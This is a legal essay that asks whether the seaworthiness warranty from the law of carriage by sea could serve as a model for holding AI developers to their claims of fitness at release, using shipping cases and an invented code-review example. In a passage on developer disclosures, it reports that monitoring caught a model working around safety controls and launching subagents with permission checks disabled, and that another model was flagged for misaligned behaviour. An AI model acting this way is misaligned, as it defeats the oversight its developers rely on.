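# Seaworthiness Warranties as a Precedent for Holding AI Developers to Their Claims of Fitness at Release

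## What shipowners promise and what AI developers say before release

In the law of carriage by sea, a ship is seaworthy if it is reasonably fit, with its crew, equipment and documents, for the ordinary perils of a particular voyage and cargo. At common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that inherited it, a shipowner who contracts to carry goods promises that the ship is seaworthy when it sails, and must pay for any loss its unfitness causes, even if nobody was careless. AI developers also make claims of fitness. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a launch announcement from Anthropic, introduced Claude Fable 5 as a model "that we've made safe for general use". Should courts treat such a claim like the shipowner's promise, so that a customer harmed by a model's unfitness at release can recover the loss without proving that the developer did anything wrong?

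Shipowners and AI developers both know most about the condition of what they prepare, while their customers entrust something valuable to it without a real chance to inspect it. A merchant with crates on the quay cannot survey the hull, and a customer cannot tell what a model will get wrong by reading its weights (the numbers that training produces). But a ship makes one voyage at a time with a cargo the owner knows about, whereas a general-purpose model goes out to a great many users on the same day, for uses that nobody has listed. Shipping law has also weakened the shipowner's promise. Under the conventions that govern most cargo today, a carrier owes only due diligence, meaning reasonable care to make the ship seaworthy.

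### A missed flaw and a $4 million loss

In an invented example, a developer releases a model that reviews computer code and presents it as a tool "for finding security flaws in web applications". That phrase is the model's *declared purpose*. The developer also publishes a list of flaw types and states that the model misses at most 2% of flaws of those types. Before release, the developer ran the model on 500 test cases, each with a known flaw of a listed type, and the model missed 6, or 1.2%.

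A customer buys access directly from the developer and runs the model over its own web application. The model's report lists no serious flaws, and the customer relies on it and puts the application into service. But the application had one flaw of a type on the list all along. An attacker finds it, and the customer loses $4 million.

Nobody in this story lied or was obviously careless. The loss does not show that the developer's statement was false, because a model that misses at most 2% of flaws will still miss some, and a customer with enough code will eventually have one of them. The customer can fairly reply that it paid for a tool that finds flaws and the tool missed the one that mattered. Cargo owners and shipowners have a similar argument after a storm about whether the ship was unfit or the weather was bad.

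### The legal terms

If the customer sues, its most natural claim is for breach of *warranty*. A warranty is a promise that something is true, and whoever gives it owes a remedy if it is false, however careful they were. Fortnow and Kim's *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services* sets out the American rule, which comes from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings that every state has adopted at least in large part. A seller gives an *express* warranty by making a factual statement or promise about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. Advertisements can count, and the buyer does not have to show particular reliance on them. The 2% figure fits this definition well. The customer would then have to prove that the true miss rate is above 2%, which would take far more than a single miss.

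An *implied* warranty is one that the law reads into a contract although nobody stated it. Under the Code's warranty of merchantability, goods from a merchant must be of average quality and fit for the ordinary purposes of goods of their kind. Its warranty of fitness for a particular purpose arises when a buyer relies on the skill or judgment of a seller who knew, or ought to have known, what the goods were wanted for. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) concludes that AI products that do not work breach both warranties. The code-review model is a harder case, because it missed only 1.2% of the flaws in its test and the same paper accepts that no model can handle every corner case perfectly. Whether that miss rate counts as average quality depends on how many flaws competing tools miss.

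Both implied warranties also depend on the Code applying, and Article 2 covers sales of goods. Fortnow and Kim point out that a model customers reach online may count as a service, and that a licence agreement governs a product the supplier licenses rather than sells. In either case, the supplier's own terms would probably settle most of the dispute.

A *representation* is a statement of fact that persuades someone to enter a contract but need not become a promise in it. A false representation can also lead to a remedy, but how good the remedy is often depends on whether the speaker was dishonest or careless. A *fitness representation* is a developer's statement, before or at release, of what people can safely and reliably use a model for. Much of the disagreement over AI developers is about when such a statement should count as a warranty.

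In *negligence* the customer would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. A lack of care would be hard to show, because the developer tested the model and published a figure higher than the rate it measured. Courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, where nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main rule for developers of general-purpose models. It would extend the duty of care to economic injury where a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, but a model that overlooks a flaw hardly fits that description.

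Under *no-fault liability*, also called strict liability, a defendant can be liable however careful they were. The shipowner's common-law promise of seaworthiness is an example, and so is any warranty. The claimant must still show that the ship or the model was unfit.

The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal, because the side that bears it loses if there isn't enough evidence. In the code-review case, the developer has the 500 test cases and the training records, while the customer has only one missed flaw. Ramakrishnan would help claimants like this one while still requiring fault. Where a model "clearly contravenes legitimate expectations of safe performance", a claimant could get to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A published miss rate would presumably help establish those expectations. It might well help the developer, since it warns customers that the model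 will miss some flaws.

A *disclaimer* is a contract term that excludes or limits a warranty or liability, as when a supplier provides software "as is". Contracts ordinarily bind only the people who make them, which can hurt either the customer or the developer. If the customer had bought the reviewer from a *deployer*, a business that builds the developer's model into its own product, the customer would have had no contract with the developer and perhaps no warranty claim against it (American warranty law does protect some third parties, as *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* notes). The developer's disclaimer might not have bound the customer either. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) gives the example of AI software inside a car. The software supplier and the car maker may agree to exclude an implied warranty, but they are unlikely to succeed in passing that exclusion on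 to the car's buyer.

### What developers publish

Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, make statements about fitness in several documents published around a release. The longest is usually the *system card*, which describes the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas: catastrophic risk, cyber abilities, the handling of harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model does what its developer and users intend), the model's welfare, and capabilities in fields such as coding and healthcare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers many of the same areas and has separate chapters on hallucinations and on how well overseers can monitor the model.

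Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house. It offers the same underlying model in two versions. Fable is for general use, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards in some fields, is for vetted users. Anthropic marks which version each result in the card belongs to, but a buyer who wants to rely on a score has to check that it belongs to the version being sold.

Developers are fairly frank about limits in the cards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and that on factual questions without reference material it gives both more right answers and more wrong ones than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the developer's finding that the next version shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature with only shallow relevance to the task. These admissions have legal weight because liability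 depends partly on a system's limitations and whether the purchaser knew of them, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*. In the code-review case, the list of flaw types similarly limits the developer's claims, because the developer has made no statement about flaws that are not on it.

A *risk report* sets out a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk and the reasoning behind it, so a company that wants to know whether an AI code reviewer will catch its bugs learns little from one. Each later system card records what a new model changes in that assessment. With the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The reason, given in its August 2026 Risk Report, was greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Part of this work also helps meet transparency rules in California and the European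 Union.

The statements differ in how useful they would be to a court. Test results are the most definite. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or launching subordinate agents with permission checks disabled, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". That figure can be checked, but it covers only use inside Anthropic and only the cases the monitoring caught. OpenAI reported that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its model Sol. A buyer can learn from this that Astra did better than Sol, but not how often either was flagged.

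Test results can also be mistaken. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the change log of its GPT-6 Astra card, dated September 3, that it had revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because of a misconfiguration. Under a warranty rule, someone would have to decide which scores a customer who signed up between those dates could hold OpenAI to. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also has a change log.

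Descriptions of use are much looser and tend to appear in launch announcements and on product pages. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as "our efficient, versatile model for everyday work". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, offers that model for "the hardest knowledge work and coding problems". Statements this broad would be hard to prove false. A heading in the OpenAI announcement, "Professional outputs that match industry standards", comes closer to a warranty because it resembles the average quality that merchantability requires.

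Announcements also describe individual achievements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during prerelease testing. This is strong evidence of what the models can do, but a customer with a web application to protect needs to know how often a model fails at routine work, which a single success does not show, however impressive it is.

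Outright promises are rarer and mostly concern the developer's own conduct. Anthropic writes in the 5.1 card that "we commit to regularly evaluate our models against catastrophic risk thresholds". It could keep that commitment even if the model did its customers' work badly. The claim to have made Fable 5 "safe for general use" is closer to a promise of seaworthiness, because it asserts that the model is fit for a stated use at release. But the passage that follows it in the announcement is about safeguards against misuse, especially in cybersecurity, so a court could reasonably read "safe" as a statement about danger to other people, not about whether the model does the customer's work correctly.

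None of these statements gives an error rate for a stated purpose, as the invented developer does with its 2%. The real product most like the code reviewer is probably Claude Security, which Anthropic describes in the 5.1 card as scanning codebases for vulnerabilities and suggesting patches "for human review", so some of the checking is left to the customer. The contract terms may leave the customer much more of it. Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties* (2024) contrasts the grand claims of AI marketing with the inconspicuous warranty and remedies terms, where a reader can find what the developer really thinks of the product.

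### Who has made the comparison

No published work appears to argue directly that AI developers should owe something like the seaworthiness warranty, so anyone making that case has to draw on both shipping law and AI liability scholarship. The AI scholars mainly debate negligence, strict liability and product liability. Ramakrishnan observes that much of their writing predates general-purpose models and concerns narrow systems such as self-driving cars and medical devices.

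The closest published discussion is about ships steered by software. Lawyers at Reed Smith, a firm with a shipping practice, have asked whether responsibility for seaworthiness could move from the shipowner to the manufacturer or programmer of a vessel's automated functions. That would place the shipowner's duty on a software maker, but only for software that runs a ship.

Splash247's *AI and automated ships pose new challenges in casualty liability* reports that Sir Nigel Teare, a former Admiralty judge in England, distinguishes a defect in an automated vessel's software from an error by the artificial intelligence itself. A vessel that errs because of a software defect would presumably be unseaworthy, he said, although an owner who owed only due diligence would not be in breach unless it could and should have found the defect before the voyage. An error by the artificial intelligence itself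 might instead count as negligent navigation, as if the officer of the watch had made it. The code-review model's failure to catch the flaw could be either a defect present at release or a mistake made in use. The model had the same weights when it caught 494 flaws in testing, and it is not clear that a neural network has a defect separate from the mistakes it makes.

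## The seaworthiness warranty: what it covers and why fault does not matter

The shipowner's promise goes back at least to *Lyon v Mells* (1804), where Lord Ellenborough held that anyone who carries goods for hire promises a vessel fit for the purpose "for which he offers and holds it forth to the public". Lord Hamblen quotes the passage when tracing the rule's history in the UK Supreme Court judgment *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021). The law implied the warranty, but what the owner had to provide depended on the purpose for which he had offered the vessel, which is similar to an AI developer's declared purpose.

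### Armour plates, portholes and a bad weld

The US Supreme Court's opinion in *The Caledonia* (1895) recounts the leading English case, *Kopitoff v Wilson* (1876). A ship left Hull for the Russian port of Cronstadt with a cargo of heavy iron armour plates. One plate broke loose and went through the side, and the ship sank in deep water with everything aboard. Mr Justice Blackburn told the jury that the owner had warranted that the ship was fit, not merely that he had honestly tried to make it fit. He asked them whether the ship, with the plates stowed as they were, was reasonably fit for the ordinary perils of that voyage at that season and, if not, whether its unfitness caused the loss. The jury did not have to decide how careful the owner had been. They did not have to find a fault in the hull either, because bad stowage could make the ship unfit.

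A year later, in *Steel v State Line Steamship Co* (1877), Blackburn, by then Lord Blackburn, had to decide when an open porthole makes a ship unseaworthy. Sea water had come through a porthole about a foot above the waterline and damaged a cargo of wheat. The bill of lading, which sets out the terms for carrying the goods, excused the owner for the crew's negligence but not for unseaworthiness. Blackburn said a ship is unfit if a porthole is open on the orlop deck, the lowest in the ship, with cargo piled against it so that nobody can see it or reach it quickly. If the open porthole is in a cabin where the crew can shut it as soon as the sea gets rough, the ship is fit, and leaving it open in bad weather is negligence.

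The jury had not said which kind of porthole this was, so the House of Lords sent the case back to Scotland for a second trial. The second jury found for the cargo owners, who recovered £2,793 with interest. In *Steel & Craig v. State Line Steamship Company* (1878), the Court of Session nevertheless made them pay for the first trial, because they had not raised seaworthiness there. The presiding judge remained convinced that, on the cargo owners' own account, the crew could have closed the porthole at any time during the voyage.

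Later cases followed the contrast. In *Gilroy Sons and Co v W R Price and Co* (1892), the House of Lords held a ship unseaworthy because a pipe had no protective casing and the crew could not reach it without moving cargo. In *The Silvia* (1895), a ship left Cuba in fine weather with glass covers closed over its ports and the stronger iron covers left open, and the glass in one of them broke in rough seas within hours. The Circuit Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that ship seaworthy because the crew needed only a few moments to open the hatch and close the iron covers. Hamblen says the general question is whether one would reasonably expect somebody to fix the defect before it became dangerous. A blind spot in the code-review model would be more like the porthole behind the cargo, because a clean report gives the customer no reason to look for it.

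In *The Glenfruin* (1885), a steamship's crank shaft broke in ordinary weather because of a flaw in the weld that nobody could have discovered beforehand. The court still held the owner liable, because he had promised a reasonably fit ship and the flawed shaft made it unfit.

### The cattle on the Caledonia

The American courts reached the same position in two steps. In *The Edwin I Morrison* (1894), the charter expressly promised a ship "tight, staunch, strong, and in every way fitted for the voyage", and the US Supreme Court held that a hidden defect was no excuse. The Caledonia's owners had made no such express promise.

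In June 1885 a dealer named Goldsmith put 274 cattle aboard the Caledonia at Boston, bound for Deptford. He sent fodder for fifteen days, a day or two more than the passage usually took. On the ninth day, in smooth weather, the propeller shaft broke. Extraordinarily heavy seas on earlier voyages had weakened it. The usual methods of inspection would not have revealed the weakness even if the owners had taken the shaft out, and nobody proved them negligent. The voyage lasted 25 days, the cattle went on short rations, and they arrived thin, after the market had fallen. Goldsmith lost $7,850, half from the animals' lost weight and half from the lower price.

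The owners accepted that the law implies a warranty of seaworthiness but argued that it did not cover defects that ordinary inspection would miss. Chief Justice Fuller answered that the owner would then be promising only that he had "honestly done his best", whereas the promise was that the ship "is really fit". He thought marine insurance made this obvious. A merchant who insured cargo gave the insurer an absolute warranty that the ship was seaworthy, and Fuller took the shipowner's warranty to the merchant to be equally broad. *The Glenfruin* and a line of older English and American authority also supported him.

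The owners' best precedent was *Readhead v Midland Railway* (1869), in which a hidden flaw in a carriage's running gear injured a passenger and the English court held that the railway had promised only to take due care. Fuller replied that the law had always treated carriers of goods more strictly than carriers of passengers, and that the Caledonia's owners were common carriers, who carry goods for anyone willing to pay. He described the law accurately, but it left Goldsmith's cattle better protected than a train passenger. His reliance on common-carrier status also fits awkwardly with his own account of *Kopitoff*, where he noted that the warranty binds shipowners whether or not they are common carriers. Anyone who thinks AI developers should owe only reasonable care can cite *Readhead* as evidence that the common law never imposed a no-fault promise for every hidden flaw.

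Justice Brown, writing for the three dissenters, conceded for the purposes of the case that a shipowner must pay when a hidden defect destroys or directly damages the cargo, but he denied that this applied to delay. Courts had long held carriers to a strict duty to deliver goods safely, but only to reasonable diligence in delivering them on time. He cited cases involving a canal boat held up after a collision, cattle that missed a market because of snow, and hampers of poultry that arrived late because another company's train had an accident. He said carriers were strictly liable for lost goods because they had sole custody and the goods' owner could not guard against theft or neglect, and that these reasons did not apply to a late arrival.

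The majority replied briefly that the delay followed from a breach of warranty, so the owners' lack of fault did not matter. The majority seems right on this point, because in the cases Brown relied on, something outside the boat or train held it up. None of them involved a carrier that had promised a fit vehicle and set off in an unfit one. Brown's objection does show how much a strict warranty can cover once a court has found a breach, since the warranty here covered a fall in the price of beef as well as harm to the animals.

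### A strict duty with a relative standard

Although liability for unfitness is strict, a ship only has to be reasonably fit for the service. "Perfection is unattainable", Judge Brown (a different Brown) wrote in *The Rover* (1887), in the District Court for the Southern District of New York. Under the usual test, a ship is unseaworthy if it has a defect that a prudent owner, had he known of it, would have put right before sending the ship to sea. The test comes from the 1900 edition of Carver's treatise on carriage by sea, and Mr Justice Channell adopted it in *McFadden v Blue Star Line* (1905).

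This prudent owner test measures how serious the defect was, regardless of how hard it was to discover. The words "had he known" mean that the imaginary owner knows about the defect even if the real one had no way of finding it. The test therefore differs from negligence, although both depend on what a careful person would do. The Glenfruin was unseaworthy because no prudent owner would have taken her to sea knowing about the weld.

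Under this test, the code-review model's 1.2% miss rate would probably not make it unfit. The developer knew roughly what the rate was, and a careful developer could still release the tool with a published ceiling of 2%. But suppose the trained model missed nearly every flaw of one listed type, and the 500 test cases included too few of that type for anyone to notice. A careful developer who knew this would have fixed the problem or taken the type off the list, so the model would be unfit however reasonable the testing had been.

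Viscount Sumner said in 1927 that the standard of seaworthiness is relative to "the state of knowledge and the standards prevailing at the material time". An owner is therefore liable for a crack in his ship's shaft that nobody could have found, but not for leaving out equipment that nobody yet thought necessary. *The Rover* quotes an earlier judgment to the same effect, that a ship can be seaworthy "although subsequent experience might recommend additional precautions". The standard rises as practice improves, and Hamblen gives shipbuilding, equipment and navigation as examples. A court applying this to AI models would have to check what was standard when each model was released, since a test that was unusual then may be routine a few months later.

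The standard also varies with the ship, the cargo and the voyage. A vessel that could safely take flour across a harbour in July might be unfit to take beef across the Atlantic, and the owner promises only that the ship is fit for the agreed cargo and voyage.

*The Aquacharm* (1982) limits the prudent owner test. The master had loaded so much cargo at Baltimore that the ship could not pass through the Panama Canal on its way to Japan. A prudent owner who knew would certainly have corrected this before the ship left. But the mistake caused only delay and expense and did not endanger the ship or cargo, so the Court of Appeal held that the ship was seaworthy. Hamblen concludes that in borderline cases a court must first decide whether the defect affects the ship's ability to carry the goods safely. Goldsmith's loss also came from delay, but a steamship whose propeller shaft snaps in mid-Atlantic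 is plainly less safe. Many complaints about AI models would resemble *The Aquacharm*. A code-reviewing model might disappoint customers because it is slow or expensive and still be fit to find flaws.

### Fitness beyond the hull

Seaworthiness came to cover almost anything the cargo needs to arrive safely. In the US Supreme Court's *The Southwark* (1903), a steamer carried dressed beef from Philadelphia to Liverpool in a refrigerated compartment. The refrigerating machinery broke down within three hours of sailing, and again after a repair, and the meat arrived mouldy and slimy. The court rejected the owner's argument that keeping meat cold was a separate service, like running a cold store on land. It said that owners of such ships invite trade "upon the representation, actual or implied" that the equipment will keep meat in proper condition, and that the shipper has no control over the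 equipment. A ship whose refrigeration could not do this was unseaworthy for beef, even if it was safe at sea. Among the old cases, this is about the closest parallel to a developer's claim that its system is fit for use.

Hamblen lists many other extensions. A ship can be unseaworthy because of out-of-date charts, inadequate piping plans, a crew that lacks some essential skill or knowledge, or the absence of a proper system for maintaining the engines or preventing fires. A ship's past can also make it unfit. One ship due to carry lemons from Naples to Marseille had earlier called at Mombasa, a plague port. It was unseaworthy when it set out because the authorities in Marseille were bound to fumigate it, which would damage the fruit. In *The Clan Gordon* (1923) the House of Lords held owners liable because they had not passed the builders' loading instructions on to the master. Fitness can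 therefore include good documentation and making sure it reaches the person who needs it.

The case before Hamblen, which went further, arose in 2011 when the container ship CMA CGM Libra ran aground while leaving the Chinese port of Xiamen. The crew had received a warning that the water outside the marked channel was shallower in many places than the charts showed, but had not recorded this on the working chart or in the passage plan, the written voyage plan. The master took the ship out of the channel and it hit a shoal. Sir Nigel Teare, the judge who distinguishes software defects from errors by an AI, tried the case and found the ship unseaworthy. The owners appealed, arguing that unseaworthiness has to be an attribute of the ship and that a poor passage plan is just poor navigation.

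The Supreme Court rejected the argument. A navigational mistake made before departure can leave the ship unfit, whether one calls the mistake the cause of the unfitness or the unfitness itself. By the same reasoning, it might not matter much whether the code-review model's miss was a defect or an error. A court could ask whether the model already had a serious tendency to make that error at release.

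### The reasons courts gave

Mr Justice Field set out the insurance argument in *Kopitoff*. A merchant who insures a cargo impliedly warrants to the insurer that the ship is seaworthy. The insurer pays if a storm sinks a seaworthy ship, but can refuse if the ship sinks because it was unseaworthy. The merchant then needs a claim against the shipowner. If the shipowner were liable only for carelessness, a merchant whose goods were lost because of an undiscoverable flaw would recover from nobody. If the shipowner gives the merchant the same warranty that the merchant gives the insurer, the two contracts together provide what Field called "complete indemnity". Justice Brown had used the same argument as a district judge, and the majority in *The Caledonia* quoted him, although he dissented in that case.

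It explains why merchants wanted a strict warranty better than it explains why shipowners should have given one, since insurers could have closed the gap just as well by waiving the warranty in their own policies. They eventually did much of this, and the London insurance market's standard cargo clauses now waive the warranty of seaworthiness, at least where the cargo owner did not know the ship was unfit.

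The two contracts never matched perfectly, because breaching a warranty has harsher consequences in marine insurance. Section 39 of the UK's Marine Insurance Act 1906 implies a warranty in every voyage policy (one that covers a particular voyage) that the ship is seaworthy when the voyage begins. Under the Act as passed, a breach ended all the insurer's liability from that moment, even for unrelated losses. A shipowner, by contrast, pays only for loss that the unfitness caused. If a ship sailed with defective charts and lightning then set fire to the cargo, the insurer could refuse to pay because of the charts, and the shipowner could refuse because the charts had not caused the fire.

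The Insurance Act 2015 has softened this. A breach now suspends the cover until someone remedies it, and an insurer generally cannot rely on a breach that could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. Fault does matter under policies that cover a period of time, which never contained the implied warranty. Under those, the insurer can refuse a claim for unseaworthiness only if the insured knowingly sent an unseaworthy ship to sea and the unseaworthiness caused the loss.

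Girvin (2017) warns against automatically applying insurance cases to the carriage of goods, as many older judgments did. *The Caledonia* is open to that criticism because Fuller treats the insurance rule as if it settled the carriage rule. The argument would also give little help to the code-review customer unless its own insurance policy depended on the model being fit. Without such a term, an unfit model would create no gap in insurance cover for the developer's warranty to fill.

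A more general reason for the warranty was that it removes temptation, though this does not explain why fault is irrelevant. Justice Curtis, in an insurance case quoted in *The Caledonia*, said that the warranty takes away all temptation "to expose life and property to the dangers of the seas" in unfit ships. An owner who could collect insurance on a rotten ship might well be tempted to send it to sea, but liability for negligence would deal with an owner who knew the ship was rotten, and a flaw that the owner could not discover would not tempt him.

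The argument is stronger for the cases in between. The Caledonia's shaft had been through very heavy seas, and its owners could presumably have known this, though no inspection would have shown the damage. Strict liability gives shipowners a reason to replace a shaft after hard use, or to buy a heavier one, even when a court might not find them negligent for keeping it. It also spares the cargo owner from proving what the shipowner knew, which is often the hardest part of a negligence claim.

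In *The Rover*, Judge Brown offered a plainer justification: "Either the ship or the freighter must bear such risks" (the freighter is the person shipping the goods). That would be equally true if the law put the risk on the freighter. *Seaworthiness* (1966), a comparative survey, explains why owners felt the warranty treated them unfairly. A ship is complex, reasonable care will not find some of its defects, and owners leave maintenance and inspection to experts and registered surveyors. The owner may know no more than the freighter about a flaw inside a weld.

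The US Supreme Court's point about refrigerated ships is the most convincing reason to hold owners liable without fault. The owner offers the ship for a particular purpose, controls it, and can charge a price that reflects the promise that it is fit, while the shipper can do nothing about the ship's condition. This reason doesn't depend on the wording of insurance policies or on anyone being dishonest. It also applies fairly well to a developer that sells a model for a declared purpose, although a developer that has never learned what a particular customer wants the model for is in a weaker position to promise fitness than an owner who has agreed to carry beef.

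### Proof and remedies

Unseaworthiness can be difficult to prove when the evidence has sunk with the ship. *Klein and Others (Owners of The 'Tatjana') v Lindsay and Others* (1911) confirms that whoever alleges unseaworthiness must prove it, even if the ship breaks down or sinks soon after leaving port. But a court may presume that the ship was unfit from facts such as its age, the lack of a recent survey, an insurer's refusal to cover it, and a breakdown almost as soon as it puts to sea. In *Klein*, the presumptions were strong enough for the House of Lords to require the owner to prove that the ship was seaworthy.

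In *The Southwark*, likewise, the refrigeration broke down within three hours, so the owner had to show that it had been fit at departure, and could not. An inspector had found nothing wrong before the ship sailed, but he had looked at the machinery only from the outside. The engineers said they had often taken the temperature of the meat room while it was cooling, but they had kept no record. The court observed that a thermometer and a written log would have settled the question, and it resolved the doubt against the owner.

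In *The Rover*, the cargo owners recovered nothing. The ship's crank shaft broke in a violent gale in the Florida straits, and heavy rolling during the repair crushed a cargo of bananas. The shaft had served well for 11 years and was 25% larger than the rules required, so the court presumed that it had been sound. The cargo owners brought eminent experts who saw signs of a bad weld in the broken metal, and the shipowners brought as many who did not. The crew had strapped the broken parts together and run the engine for another 60 hours, which wore down the surfaces the experts were arguing about. The judge admitted that the rule on hidden defects "operates harshly upon ship-owners", so he required convincing proof of a serious flaw, and he did not find it. A strict rule helps a claimant much less when experts disagree about what was wrong, as they easily might over a neural network.

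The claimant must also prove causation, the second of the questions in *Kopitoff*. In the Libra case, the judge found that the master would most probably have stayed in the channel if the chart had carried the warning. The code-review customer would likewise have to show that some unfitness in the model caused it to miss the flaw, and that the customer would have fixed the flaw if the report had mentioned it.

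The ordinary remedy is damages. In *The Caledonia* these included the fall in the market price, because both sides knew when they made the contract that Goldsmith would sell the cattle on the first market day after they arrived. Whether the customer can also end the contract depends on how serious the breach is. In the leading case, *Hong Kong Fir Shipping v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha*, the charterers had hired a ship for two years. It had engine trouble and an incompetent engine-room crew, and it was out of service for five weeks and then for another fifteen. The charterers declared the contract over, and the owners sued them.

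In *Hong Kong Fir Shipping Co Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd* (1961), the Court of Appeal decided for the owners. The charterers still had 17 months of use left, so the breach did not go to the root of the contract, and they should have kept the ship and claimed damages for the lost weeks. This makes sense for a duty as broad as seaworthiness, which an owner can breach through a defect that takes an hour to fix. Similarly, a customer with a long subscription to an unfit code reviewer could claim its losses, but could cancel only if the unfitness took away most of what it had paid for.

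### Exception clauses

At common law an owner could contract out of the warranty, but courts made this hard. Lord Macnaghten said in *Elderslie Steamship Co v Borthwick* (1905) that an owner who wants to escape liability for an unseaworthy ship "must say so in very plain words". The same point appears in *Nelson Line, Ltd v James Nelson and Sons, Ltd* (1907) as "an ambiguous document is no protection".

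The majority in *The Caledonia* held that the bill of lading did not protect the owners from liability for a cracked propeller shaft, although it excluded loss from "delays" and from "steam boilers and machinery or defects therein". The clause did not expressly release the owners from supplying a seaworthy ship, and they had put the exceptions in for their own benefit, so any doubt counted against them. The other exceptions, which included pirates, collisions and errors by the crew, concerned events after the voyage had begun, so the court read the words about machinery in the same way. An earlier memorandum in which Goldsmith accepted all risk of accident "throughout the voyage" did not help the owners either, because the shaft was already unfit when the voyage started.

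Justice Brown also dissented on this point. He argued that an owner is already not liable when sound machinery breaks in a storm, because that is a peril of the sea. The machinery clause must therefore have been meant for hidden defects present at departure, since he could not imagine what else it was for. He saw no "magic in the words" of the implied warranty that would let it override the express terms of a contract. The majority's reading leaves the clause only a little to cover, such as machinery that wears out during the voyage. Brown's reading probably fits the words better, but the majority's makes more sense as a policy of protecting shippers from small print.

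Reading exclusion clauses narrowly worked only until shipowners wrote clearer ones. In *Cargo ex Laertes* (1887) one bill of lading described the ship as "warranted seaworthy only so far as ordinary care can provide", and the court enforced it. Hamblen notes that shipowners added wider and wider exclusions over the nineteenth century, and that the liner companies were strong enough to make cargo owners accept them. The US Harter Act of 1893 and later the Hague Rules, an international convention of 1924, were responses to these exclusions. The Hague Rules replaced the absolute promise with a duty of due diligence, which carriers cannot exclude. Most software suppliers already draft their exclusions clearly, and a court would probably find an "as is" clause plain enough to exclude an implied warranty of fitness.

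## The view that fitness at release should be warranted regardless of fault

People who want AI developers to bear the risk of hidden defects mostly want a duty that contracts cannot remove, because an absolute warranty protects few customers if a supplier can exclude it with the words "as is". Under the full form of this view, a developer would pay for losses that resulted from a model being unfit for its declared purpose at release, even if no reasonable test would have shown the problem. The standard would still be reasonable fitness, as it was for ships, so developers would not have to supply a model that never errs.

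The first argument for this view is that the developer knows more about the model than the customer does. The developer chooses the training data, runs the tests and decides which results to publish. A customer can try the code-review model on its own application, whereas Goldsmith could not test the Caledonia's propeller shaft, but the trial will show that the model missed a flaw only if the customer already knows the flaw is there. In a negligence claim, the customer would also have to show what a careful developer would have tested, in a field where good practice changes every few months. Under an absolute warranty, the customer would have to show only that the model was unfit and that this caused the loss.

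Even careful testing will miss some weaknesses, and the developer has more ways than the customer to reduce the harm these cause. It can test for longer, release the model to a few customers first, or take a doubtful flaw type off its list. Liability for negligence gives the developer little reason to do more than a court would consider reasonable, whereas strict liability makes a precaution worthwhile whenever it costs less than the losses it prevents. The developer can also spread the remaining losses over all its customers through the price.

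The argument supports a strict duty to supply a fit model better than it supports unlimited compensation when the model turns out to be unfit. The missed flaw cost this customer $4 million. The same miss on a hobbyist's website might cost nothing, though both may pay the same subscription. This customer knows what its application protects and could hire a human reviewer for the parts that matter most. Fuller could hold the Caledonia's owners liable for the fall in the cattle market because they knew when Goldsmith meant to sell, but a developer with a million subscribers it has never spoken to has no comparable knowledge of what each could lose.

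### Who comes close to this view

Deborah Raji and three co-authors relied on implied warranties in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), written when a common complaint about AI products was that they did not work at all. They sorted through 283 reported failures from the previous decade, and they open with a Michigan algorithm that wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of benefit fraud. They thought existing law was enough to deal with products like that and did not ask for a stricter rule. The paper is now mostly of historical interest on this point, because the harder cases in 2026 involve models that do their job well but have a gap nobody has noticed.

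Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants strict liability for a different reason. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, where a company pays for the damage however carefully it worked. He would add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked a catastrophe too large for any court to compensate. Care is no defense under Weil's rule, just as it is none under the seaworthiness warranty, but his rule would apply regardless of whether a model is good at its work, and the developer's claims about the model would hardly matter.

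Mark Geistfeld's proposal is closer to the shipping rule. Geistfeld, a law professor who leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, summarised his July 2026 article on strict products liability in The ALI Adviser. American courts often follow the Institute's Restatements, and the third Restatement of tort law defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design. An airbag can meet its specifications and still fail to save a passenger, but an AI safeguard may have a design goal as broad as "filter harmful content", so every failure departs from the design. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" because a developer who adds a safeguard becomes strictly liable whenever it fails.

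His remedy is to return to the rule in the second Restatement, which he reads as a warranty imposed by tort law. The injured person needs no contract with the maker, and a disclaimer does not defeat the claim. The maker is liable if the product performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, and consumers who have been adequately warned still expect some risk. Like the seaworthiness warranty, this rule imposes liability without fault but does not require perfection. It also lets developers avoid liability by giving warnings severe enough to lower what consumers expect. Shipowners could do something similar by offering a vessel only for harbour work, but they lost the ocean trade if they did, whereas a developer probably loses no customers by putting a warning deep in a long system card.

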